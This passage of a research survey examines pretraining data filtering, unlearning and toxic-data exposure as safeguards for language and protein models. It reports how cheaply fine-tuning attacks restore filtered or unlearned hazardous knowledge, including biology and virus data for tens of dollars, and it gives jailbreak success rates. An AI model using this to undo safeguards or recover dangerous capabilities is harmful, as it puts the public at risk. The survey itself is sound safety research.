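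The factor of 7,000 measures the gap between filtered and unfiltered models, which widens with scale because unfiltered models get better at medicine faster. Filtered models still improve as they grow, so the factor doesn't mean they are almost totally ignorant, but the results of more direct tests were still impressive. Filtered models scored close to chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams. Token-filtered models also did badly on ordinary health questions. One wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria", and a judging model rated their answers at most a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's.

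Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered one. As a comparison they used RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's processing of a topic. At 1.8 billion parameters, the attacker needed these amounts of text, relative to the model that had gone through RMU:

| Safeguard | Fine-tuning text needed to undo it |
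|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 times as much |
| Token filtering, loss masking | 3 times as much |
| Token filtering, removal | 13 times as much |

Document filtering does only slightly better than unlearning here, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found it more than ten times as durable as their post-training defenses. The two experiments differ in topic, model size, unlearning method and measure of success, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they do suggest that the large advantage in *Deep Ignorance* may not carry over to every document filter. The filter's thoroughness seems to matter a lot. When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Removing more text than necessary can make up for a poor classifier, but it somewhat weakens the model's other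 abilities.

A common worry is that filtering leaves a model unable to recognize what it should refuse. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained chat versions of their models to decline health questions and answer everything else. On new health questions, the model with medical tokens removed refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model distinguished poorly between the two kinds of request, refusing ordinary ones almost as often as health questions.

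Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Medical terms are unfamiliar to a model that has never trained on them, so it can easily learn to refuse when they appear. If this is right, filtered models should struggle to distinguish two unfamiliar subjects, and Rathi and Radford found that they were worse than unfiltered models at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach a filtered model to refuse a missing subject entirely, but would have trouble teaching it to refuse one part and discuss another. Unfamiliarity also wouldn't help a model recognize abuse or threats, which consist of ordinary words.

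Larger models might also overcome filtering because they can learn from less data. Rathi and Radford warn that a capable enough model could pick up a dangerous skill from the few passages the filter misses, or from a handful of examples in the prompt. A reader of O'Brien's notes raised a related objection, that a model might work out the missing facts from general chemistry and physics if someone asked for them indirectly. The developer could then prevent this only by damaging the general reasoning that makes the model useful. No model in these experiments was capable enough to test this objection.

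### Relearning viruses for eighty dollars

The most direct challenge to the durability of filtering comes from biology models, which are smaller than chatbots and usually have open weights. A protein language model reads a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and trains by filling in hidden letters. Researchers use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The same skill could help someone design a more dangerous virus.

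Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all available proteins and others on filtered data. The filters ranged from removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans (about 0.11% of the data) to removing every viral protein and its close relatives (about 4.8%). Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, as did some of the team behind *Deep Ignorance*.

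As in Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering had a bigger effect on bigger models. One test measured the rank correlation between the models' predictions about mutations and laboratory measurements, which is 1 when the two orderings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. On viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, but by only 0.071 with filtering. On non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering.

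But the losses were very uneven. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about three quarters of the largest filtered model's loss in predicting hidden letters. On mutations in the influenza family, the same model did almost as well as the unfiltered one, so a developer who looked only at the average would have wrongly thought that the filter protected against flu.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins and recorded when each matched an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how much computation this took for the slowest group of viral proteins, in exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations), and the cost in dollars at their rate of $4 per hour for an H100 chip.

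| Parameters | Computation to catch up (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million or fewer | under 0.04 | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

The 650-million-parameter model caught up on a group of especially dangerous pathogens for about $4 to $6, and on influenza A for at most $2. The most worrying viruses were not the ones it took longest to catch up on. After fine-tuning, the largest model was as good a starting point for further work as one trained on unfiltered data.

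The training needed to undo the filter rises steeply with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become an obstacle for much larger models. But the original training also takes more compute as models grow. At every size tested, the filtered models caught up within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the roughly 315 billion they had trained on. If that ratio held for larger models, anyone with a small fraction of the original compute could undo the filter.

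The ratio might not hold. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover, while Rathi and Radford found that they needed a smaller share. The results may have differed because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. Maiwald and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so small differences between sizes could be due to chance.

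Related but harmless data also restored part of the lost ability. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its predictions about viral mutations improved enough to close 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model improved with the same training, so it stayed ahead. O'Brien and colleagues' models had learned no biology from encyclopedia text, but protein data is a more demanding test because it is closer to virology. A research laboratory is also quite likely to fine-tune a model on such data.

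Other researchers had already reached a similar conclusion about Evo 2, a published DNA model trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, report that the 7-billion-parameter version regained abilities involving the excluded viruses after 50 steps of fine-tuning, which took less than an hour on one H100. The study behind that result, Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, also found signs that the model held some of the dangerous information before fine-tuning, since a simple statistical readout of its internal activations could extract it.

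### What does it cost to undo a filter?

Maiwald and colleagues used the same method to estimate the cost of reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). O'Brien and colleagues ran four fine-tuning attacks in about 17 hours on two H200 chips, so one attack takes roughly 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 per chip-hour. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100.

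The arithmetic is sound, but "reversing" may be too strong. In the protein study, recovery meant matching the unfiltered model. O'Brien reports that the filtered language models were still well short of that after the full 300 million tokens. So $50 is the price of O'Brien and colleagues' attack, which restored only part of the lost knowledge. A longer attack might restore the rest, and it would not cost much more.

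O'Brien and colleagues conceded that last point in 2025, writing that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands. They expected the main obstacle to be data. They pointed out that WMDP's datasets and exams cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they cover material chosen to be fairly harmless. Truly dangerous documents should be harder to collect and would take more expertise to judge. They put the likely cost at tens of thousands of dollars. They did not release the documents they had filtered out, because that would have done this work for an attacker.

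Maiwald and colleagues don't really dispute this. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable data, and they acknowledge that the attacker may not. For proteins the assumption is reasonable, because most of the sequences the developer removed are in public databases, sorted by virus, and an attacker can download them.

For text, the truth probably lies between the two estimates. The $200,000 covered exam questions as well as documents, and an attacker needs only the documents. The papers in the biology collection were published research, and anything a filter removes from a web crawl was already on the web. The attacker would mostly be paying to find and sort the right documents, and language models keep making that work cheaper. However, published papers may leave out the practical details that matter most for a weapon. Nobody has measured how well fine-tuning on these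 papers teaches a model to give real help, so both sides rely on exams and predictions instead.

Attackers' lack of skill may offer less protection than it used to. Maiwald and colleagues note that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a model, but GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* lists removing safeguards from open biology models among the tasks language models can now help with. It concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them outright.

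O'Brien has become less optimistic too. In the autumn of 2026 he wrote that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, and that his paper may have "painted a too rosy picture". The paper had argued that a model with a search tool adds little, because a person could run the same search. He now thinks this is mistaken, though it seemed reasonable for the chatbots of 2025. He wrote that he knows how to code but still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, an attacker who already has the right documents could gain a lot from a model that can read and apply them.

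O'Brien wants methods that stop an open model from learning the dangerous material later or reasoning about it in a prompt, and he thinks the science for this doesn't exist yet. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or the data, and one of their results supports controlling the data. When they left out only some families of viruses, the model generally remained weak on those families even with data from the others, so an attacker would need the missing sequences themselves. Such controls could work for new and unpublished pathogen data, but they come too late for anything already in a public database.

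## Do dangerous facts come back when they are removed after training?

Filtering training data only helps developers who are about to train a new model. Developers who already have one can try unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. An unlearned model can score as low on a biology exam as a filtered model that never read the material, even though it did read the material and was later trained not to show what it had learned. If filtered models are hard to retrain because the facts are missing, unlearned models with equally low scores should recover the facts much faster.

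### How unlearning works

Most methods use two collections of text. The forget set covers what the developer wants to remove, and the retain set covers what the model should keep. In the simplest method, gradient difference, the training program adjusts the weights θ to minimize

*J*(θ) = −*L*<sub>forget</sub>(θ) + α · *L*<sub>retain</sub>(θ).

Each *L* is a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a set of text. Ordinary training lowers the loss. The minus sign reverses this for the forget set, so the model gets worse at predicting it, while the second term keeps the model good at everything else. The developer chooses α to balance the two terms.

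Other methods disrupt the model's activations, the numbers its layers pass along as it processes text. RMU, which Rathi and Radford compared with filtering, pushes the activations for forget-set text toward a random direction and keeps those for retain-set text close to their original values.

Circuit breaking has the same two parts, but it trains the model until its activations for harmful text are at right angles to what they were before, which is meant to scramble the processing of that text. O'Brien and colleagues trained small sets of added weights at six of the model's layers to do this. Adding latent adversarial training, which also trains the model to withstand disturbances to its own activations, made little overall difference.

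Circuit breaking suppressed knowledge well, lowering scores on the multiple-choice biology exam slightly more than filtering did. But fine-tuning on encyclopedia text quickly reversed the suppression. The same text taught the filtered models no biology, so the models with circuit breaking must still have had the knowledge.

### The relearning test

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned this kind of inference into a general test, based on a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Unlearning has removed that fact only if the resulting weights would have been the same, apart from random variation, if the true year had been 1949. In symbols, *I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0, where *Y* is the answer, *U*(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and *I* is mutual information,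 which is zero when one quantity gives no information about the other.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it as follows:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts (628 questions).
4. Test it on the remaining fifth (157 questions).

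The retraining never includes the answers to the final questions. If the model can answer them afterward, the answers must still have been in its weights.

Deeb and Roger ran the test on Meta's Llama 3 8B, using gradient difference, RMU and a third method that trains the model on wrong answers. They set each method's strength so that the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on the knowledge it was supposed to keep. After retraining, the unlearned models recovered to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy. That figure overstates the recovery a little, because even a model that knows nothing gets a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 65%, for example, a recovery of 88% would mean a score of about 57%, which is still four fifths of the original lead over guessing. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the knowledge meant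 to be kept fell to 25%, the "forgotten" years came back after retraining.

The results were different for facts that the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned models on the birthdays of made-up people and then tried to remove that knowledge. RMU failed again, but after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the models recovered less than 35% of their accuracy. A model that had never seen the birthdays did about as well, reaching 31.2% after the same retraining. Researchers who test unlearning on facts they have just added may therefore greatly overestimate how well it works on facts from pretraining.

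A high score after retraining is good evidence that a method only hid the facts, but a low score is weaker evidence that it removed them. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so recovering some might not bring back the others. To check one difficult case, they taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of those birthdays by training only the second half, so the facts had to be intact in the first half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

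### Why fine-tuning hides more than it deletes

Jain and colleagues (2023), whom O'Brien and colleagues quote, had already proposed that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. Instead, it adds a minimal transformation, or "wrapper", that makes them appear to have changed. More fine-tuning on a related task then revives the hidden capability with few examples. On this account, an attacker only has to remove the wrapper that blocks an unlearned model's answers, which is much less work than teaching the model biology. The account also fits the birthday results, as Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are superficial too, and so are easier to remove completely.

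Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked at where the changes happen. They divided a model's activations into directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along each one. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation and reflect features that many texts share. Unlearning mainly changed these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change. In their simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that an attacker reverses along one direction is roughly

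1 − exp(−*c*σ²*T*),

where σ² is the variance along that direction, *T* is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as many steps to restore. Ordinary unlearning puts most of its effect exactly where an attacker can undo it fastest.

Unlearning has also proved shallow in most later tests. Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning can undo leading methods within dozens of steps. Developers often report that new defenses withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but the best result Casper and colleagues knew of from outside testers was several hundred steps. Defenses that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Łucki and colleagues ran the broadest set of attacks. According to a survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), they concluded that unlearning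 is about as robust as ordinary safety fine-tuning because both mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it.

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) presents an unlearning method that full fine-tuning can still reverse, but the developer can restore most of the effect by applying the same change to the weights again afterward. This could help a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers. It wouldn't protect published weights, because an attacker would not reapply the change.

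### Copying the behavior into a new model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence that a model's history matters as well as its behavior. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second on the English alone. They wanted to make the first model forget Korean, and used the second to show what perfect filtering would produce.

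They then tested unlearning under the best possible conditions by training the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. They trained a new model with random starting weights the same way, then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model picked it up quickly, while the other two learned more slowly and at about the same pace. The same thing happened when the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

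No test of the models' answers could have predicted this, because the answers were nearly the same. The models differed in their weights, because the bilingual model had learned Korean and kept much of that knowledge even after it was trained to act as if it had never learned the language.

Lee and colleagues then turned this into a practical method. A developer first unlearns the dangerous material in the usual way, then trains a new model from random weights to imitate the unlearned one. This second step is called distillation, and companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. The new model learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, so it picks up the useful behavior but little of the hidden knowledge. In some of the experiments, it resisted relearning almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. It was less robust when the unlearning had gone badly. In the arithmetic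 experiment, for instance, unlearning with RMU had removed much of the model's ability to add and subtract but left some of its ability to multiply and divide.

Training a new model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tested a cheaper version. They partly overwrote the unlearned model's weights with random noise, then repaired the damage by distillation. On toy tasks, more noise made the removal harder to reverse but took longer to repair. The strongest setting in these tasks matched perfect filtering with 60–80% of the computation and required labeling only 0.01% of the pretraining data. On the WMDP weapons questions, with a 2-billion-parameter Google model, the method slowed relearning but lowered the general knowledge score by almost five points, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair training, which used text amounting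 to only 0.015% of the original corpus. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that the method works on a large model with enough repair training.

### Are missing facts enough?

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove that a model can quickly learn facts its weights never encoded. One of their examples is a model with a single weight, *a*, that outputs *ax*, where *x* is either −1 or 1 and the right answer is always *x*. With *a* = 0, the model always outputs 0, which reveals nothing about the answer, so it meets Deeb and Roger's standard for complete removal. But the loss is ½(*a* − 1)², and its slope at *a* = 0 is −1, so one training step of size 1 takes *a* to 1, where every answer is correct. Similarly, a language model without virology could learn it quickly if it knows plenty of general biology.

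They also retested the models from *Deep Ignorance*. Before fine-tuning, they rescaled some weights in a way that keeps the model's outputs the same but changes how fast it learns. They then gave each model 293 updates on the biology exam's questions. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
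| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues argue from this that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance, but the results don't fully support that. On new questions, which measure knowledge better, the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind, though the runs varied enough that this could be chance. The comparison also speeds up learning in the filtered model but not in the unfiltered one. And a few hundred updates on exam questions may mostly teach exam technique, whereas the original attack used 10,000 steps on scientific papers. Rosati and colleagues do limit their conclusion about these models to the runs they tested.

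The last row of the table is more troubling for anyone who makes or buys safeguards. Rescaling made the unfiltered model look more tamper-resistant than the filtered one without removing any knowledge. An attacker who suspected this could easily reverse the rescaling. Slow relearning is therefore convincing evidence of tamper resistance only if the testers have tried hard to speed it up.

### How close does the best unlearning come to filtering?

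The best result from 2026 on the relearning test comes from Xiao and colleagues' own method, which leaves the dominant directions out when calculating the unlearning loss. This shifts the changes to directions that are harder to restore. The table gives accuracy on WMDP biology questions for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 64.0% before unlearning. The fourth column shows how much of its original lead over the 25% expected from guessing the model had after retraining. The last column gives scores on a general knowledge exam, on which the original model scored 65.1%.

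| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | Share of lead left | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 64% | 45.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 87% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 12% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + new method | 22.8% | 26.4% | 4% | 64.5% |

Like circuit breaking, MLP Breaking pushes part of the model's internal output away from its original direction. CIR, which Sondej and Yang introduced in 2025, removes the dominant directions from each weight update and accounts for most of the improvement. With both additions, the model did about as well after retraining as one that had never known the answers, and kept nearly all of its general knowledge. This is a big advance on the methods Deeb and Roger tested.

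This result doesn't show that unlearning now works as well as filtering. The retraining used at most a few hundred questions, compared with the 24,453 papers in O'Brien and colleagues' attack, and the main experiments did not include a filtered model. Xiao and colleagues' formula implies that a longer attack would recover more, although they argue that part of the change would survive even then. The method's developers also ran the test themselves, and outside testers have often broken such defenses much sooner than their developers did.

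*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds a step that makes an unlearned model harder to retrain, though the results can depend on the attack. After three passes over the relearning data, accuracy on the biology questions was 26%, compared with 51% without the step. When the attacker used 60 examples, accuracy rose to 36%, compared with 63% without the step. The step helped against both attacks, but even an attack as small as 60 examples brought back some of the knowledge.

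Direct comparisons have so far favored filtering over removal after training, and the gap seems to grow with model size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, as models got larger, the amount of retraining needed to undo the safeguard, relative to pretraining, fell faster for RMU, a method applied after training, than for filtering. RMU initially made models worse at predicting medical text than filtering did, as intended, but it lost that advantage almost as soon as fine-tuning began.

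Casper and colleagues suggested that such methods might last longer if developers ran them during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried this with medical knowledge in *DETER*. They first filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. They trained models on the rest, but after every 50 steps they took one in the opposite direction to make the model worse at predicting the most medical quarter of the removed text. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to bring each model up to the level of one trained on unfiltered text. The largest models had about a billion parameters.

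| Safeguard | Fine-tuning text needed (tokens) | Relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 20 |

Suppression barely affected the model's predictions of general text, though it harmed performance on biology slightly more than document filtering alone did. Suppression's advantage over filtering grew from a factor of 3 in the smallest models to 20 in the largest.

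This complicates the contrast between ignorant and unlearned models. The model in the last row processed medical text, but that text only ever pushed its predictions in the wrong direction, and the model was harder to teach than one that had never seen the text. O'Brien and colleagues had tried something similar by adding scientific papers with deliberately false biology to the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' exam scores, perhaps because even false biology taught them what biology questions tend to look like. Training a model against the true text may be more effective than teaching it a false version, but the two experiments differ too much to settle this.

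Glarou and Jaggi caution that their models were small, that they pretrained each one only once, and that fine-tuning eventually defeated every safeguard they tried. Undoing the strongest safeguard took 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used to pretrain the model. An attacker would need a little over 300 papers of the average length in O'Brien and colleagues' collection, instead of about 16.

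## Does a model need to have read harmful text in order to refuse harmful requests?

A developer can leave the facts of virology or medicine out of the training data, but writing abusive text doesn't require any particular facts, so filtering can't make a model unable to write it. Safety in this case therefore depends on whether the model refuses, and some researchers think filtering makes refusals less reliable.

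People who think a model needs to have read harmful text reason that it can refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones only if it can tell them apart. It learns such distinctions from examples, nearly all of which come from pretraining. Without abuse and malice in the pretraining text, the model reaches post-training with only a vague idea of what they are. It then has to learn both what harm looks like and how to respond to it from a relatively small set of example refusals. It may learn something shallow, such as declining whatever resembles the requests in that set, and miss harm that takes another form.

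Some abuse is hard to spot because it can demean a group without swear words, through a stereotype or a code word that only readers of certain forums would recognize. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind *Beyond Safe Data*, note that people often say toxic things because they don't realize how many ways there are to be toxic. They suspect that models have the same problem. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Longpre and colleagues, in which filtering toxic text out of pretraining made models worse at identifying toxicity and at most kinds of question answering.

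A model can recognize harm without refusing, though. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned three code-writing models on 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, after which the models complied with most harmful requests. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate harmful cybersecurity requests from harmless ones. In the later layers, it scored a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one more than 97% of the time, about as often as before the fine-tuning. The models still had the information needed to refuse but no longer acted on it. Exposure might therefore improve a model's recognition of harm without making it safer, so experiments need to measure both recognition and refusal.

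### Adding 4chan to the training data

Li and colleagues tested the effect of exposure to toxic text directly. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on C4, a collection of web text already filtered for toxic content, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They kept the amount of clean text constant so that no model would do worse just from reading less of it, which meant the total rose from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens as they added 4chan text. They trained two models at each level, with different random starting points.

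Their hypothesis concerns the way a model stores concepts. Many researchers think that a neural network represents a concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of its activations. A network needs more features than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles, and some features have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature *i* as its largest overlap with any other feature:

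*E*<sub>i</sub> = max<sub>j≠i</sub> |*v*<sub>i</sub> · *v*<sub>j</sub>|,

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. The product of two such directions is the cosine of the angle between them, so entanglement is 0 for a feature at right angles to all the others and 1 for a feature that shares its line with another. They take the absolute value because opposite directions are just as entangled as identical ones.

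A result called the Welch bound limits how well *N* features can avoid each other in *M* dimensions. The most entangled feature must have an entanglement of at least

√((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)).

Li and colleagues trained a toy model with 4 dimensions on data from three sources, each of which produced four distinct sequences. That makes 12 features, so the bound is √(8 / (11 × 4)) = √0.182, or about 0.43. They treat this as a minimum for the average feature, though strictly the formula applies to the worst one. Typical features in the toy models had an entanglement of about 0.8, well above the bound. When one source supplied much less data than the others, its features were even more entangled. Adding data from that source sharply reduced their entanglement toward the level of the rest.

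In a clean corpus, toxicity is like the rare source. If its direction overlaps heavily with the direction for some harmless feature, a developer can't suppress toxicity without disturbing that feature. If the developer pushes the activations 10 units away from toxicity, the harmless feature moves by 8 units when the cosine between the two directions is 0.8, and by 2 units when it is 0.2. The lower overlap lets the developer push four times as hard for the same amount of damage.

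Li and colleagues trained probes to detect toxic text from each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of the text. They did this instead of measuring entanglement in the language models themselves because nobody knows how many features a real model has. The probes' average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the model trained with none. But the exposed model had more heads with especially accurate probes, and those heads are the most useful for suppressing toxicity.

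### Is the exposed model easier to control?

To suppress toxicity, Li and colleagues used steering, which shifts a model's activations along a chosen direction while it writes. They steered 30 attention heads at three strengths, and also tried instructing the model to be respectful. The table compares the clean model with the one whose training data included 10% 4chan text. An automatic rater scored the models' output for toxicity from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts: ToxiGen, which covers 13 demographic groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of unfinished sentences that tend to get toxic endings. The last two columns show the loss on ordinary web text, where a higher number means the model has become worse at predicting language.

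| Intervention | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
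| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without intervention, the model exposed to 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, but it was less toxic under every intervention. With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%, then rose again at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's level.

However, strong steering damaged the exposed model more. Its loss rose by 0.61, which almost doubles its uncertainty about each next token, while the clean model's loss rose by 0.28. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the exposed model with strong steering of the clean one, since both end with a loss of nearly 2.9. In that comparison, the exposed model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3). Weak steering is better evidence for exposure, because it did very little damage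 to either model and the exposed model was less toxic on both sets of prompts.

Exposure to 4chan data helped with conventional post-training as well as with steering, but the size of the benefit depended heavily on the method. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the model with 10% 4chan data scored 37.6 on ToxiGen, against 39.3 for the clean model, and 25.8 against 28.0 on Real Toxicity Prompts (lower is better). These gains of about two points are much smaller than those from steering, perhaps because the examples were mostly general instructions and code. The gains were larger with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor the better one. The exposed model scored 27.5 against 38.9 on ToxiGen, and 13.0 against 29.7 on Real Toxicity Prompts.

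Li and colleagues also tested the models against jailbreaks, using a program that searches for a string of tokens to add to each harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time against both models. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the exposed one. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that toxic data can make a model more resistant to attack.

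The difference is small enough to be chance. If the two models were equally vulnerable, the best estimate of their shared rate would be 169 out of 400, or 42.25%. The standard error of the difference would be

√(0.4225 × 0.5775 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 percentage points. The observed gap of 7.5 points is about 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time. A comparison request by request could be more sensitive, since both models faced the same requests. But even a real difference might have a dull explanation. Strong steering had damaged the exposed model's command of language, and a model that writes less coherently gives fewer usable answers to harmful requests as well.

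The first row of the table matters most for published weights. Steering is an adjustment the developer makes while the model runs, so anyone who downloads the model can leave it out and would then have a model more toxic than the clean one. Exposure to 4chan gave the developer better control over the model, which helps a company that runs the model on its own servers much more than one that publishes the weights.

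### From the safest text to moral education

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, compared raw exposure, shielding and several forms of refuted exposure in one series of experiments. Their models had 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), using two classifiers and keeping the higher score. They then built up the pretraining data in steps:

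1. They began with raw web text of every score.
2. They cut this to documents that scored 0.
3. They added rewritten versions of documents that scored 1 to 3. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, kept the information but explained why the subject was sensitive. It turned a web page about a postcard of a lynching, for example, into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
4. They added refusals based on documents that scored 4 or 5. In each, one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely declines and gives a reason.
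5. They turned those dialogues into "moral education", articles that explain the ethics of the behavior in the style of an educational website.
6. They inserted a tag that means "potentially unsafe content" at random points in harmful passages, covering 5% of positions.

Every model then went through the same post-training, which included examples of refusals. Afterward, both the standard model and the safety-pretrained models rarely complied with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems unrelated to safety, and the standard model's attack success rate nearly quadrupled. The table gives the attack success rates after the math training, along with average scores on nine tests of general ability where Maini and colleagues report them.

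| Pretraining data | Attack success after math training | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Safest text only | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% | |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| The same, with harmfulness tags | about 8% | |

Filtering made the models slightly less safe, while every form of showing them harmful text with a refutation made them safer. Maini and colleagues conclude that "safety is not about censorship" and argue that the model trained on only the safest text didn't learn how to respond to unsafe patterns because it never saw them.

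The tags also allow a different way of generating text. Maini and colleagues' search method, SafeBeam, keeps several possible continuations at once and, at each step, discards the half most likely to be followed by the warning tag. The search may therefore account for as much of the final drop as the training data does, and an attacker with the weights could generate text without it. But the timing of the tags clearly mattered too. When Maini and colleagues introduced them only in fine-tuning, the attack success rate after math training was about 30%.

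### What else changed when the data was cut?

The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is the only step in this series that compares raw exposure with shielding, and the smallest. With rates near 40%, a five-point gap is distinguishable from chance only if each model is tested on roughly 750 requests or more. Even that calculation ignores differences between training runs, which can be considerable when a model learns its behavior from a large, varied corpus. The later fall from 43.8% to 20.0% is much too large to attribute to sampling error or differences between training runs.

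Keeping only documents that scored 0 also removed much more than abuse. Maini and colleagues wanted to miss as little harmful text as possible, so they accepted a strict filter that often scored harmless documents above 0. For example, one classifier they tried and rejected gave an article about a student's robotic sunglasses a 4 out of 5, and its stated reasons were self-harm and radiation. The pair of classifiers they chose was more accurate but still flagged a lot of safe text.

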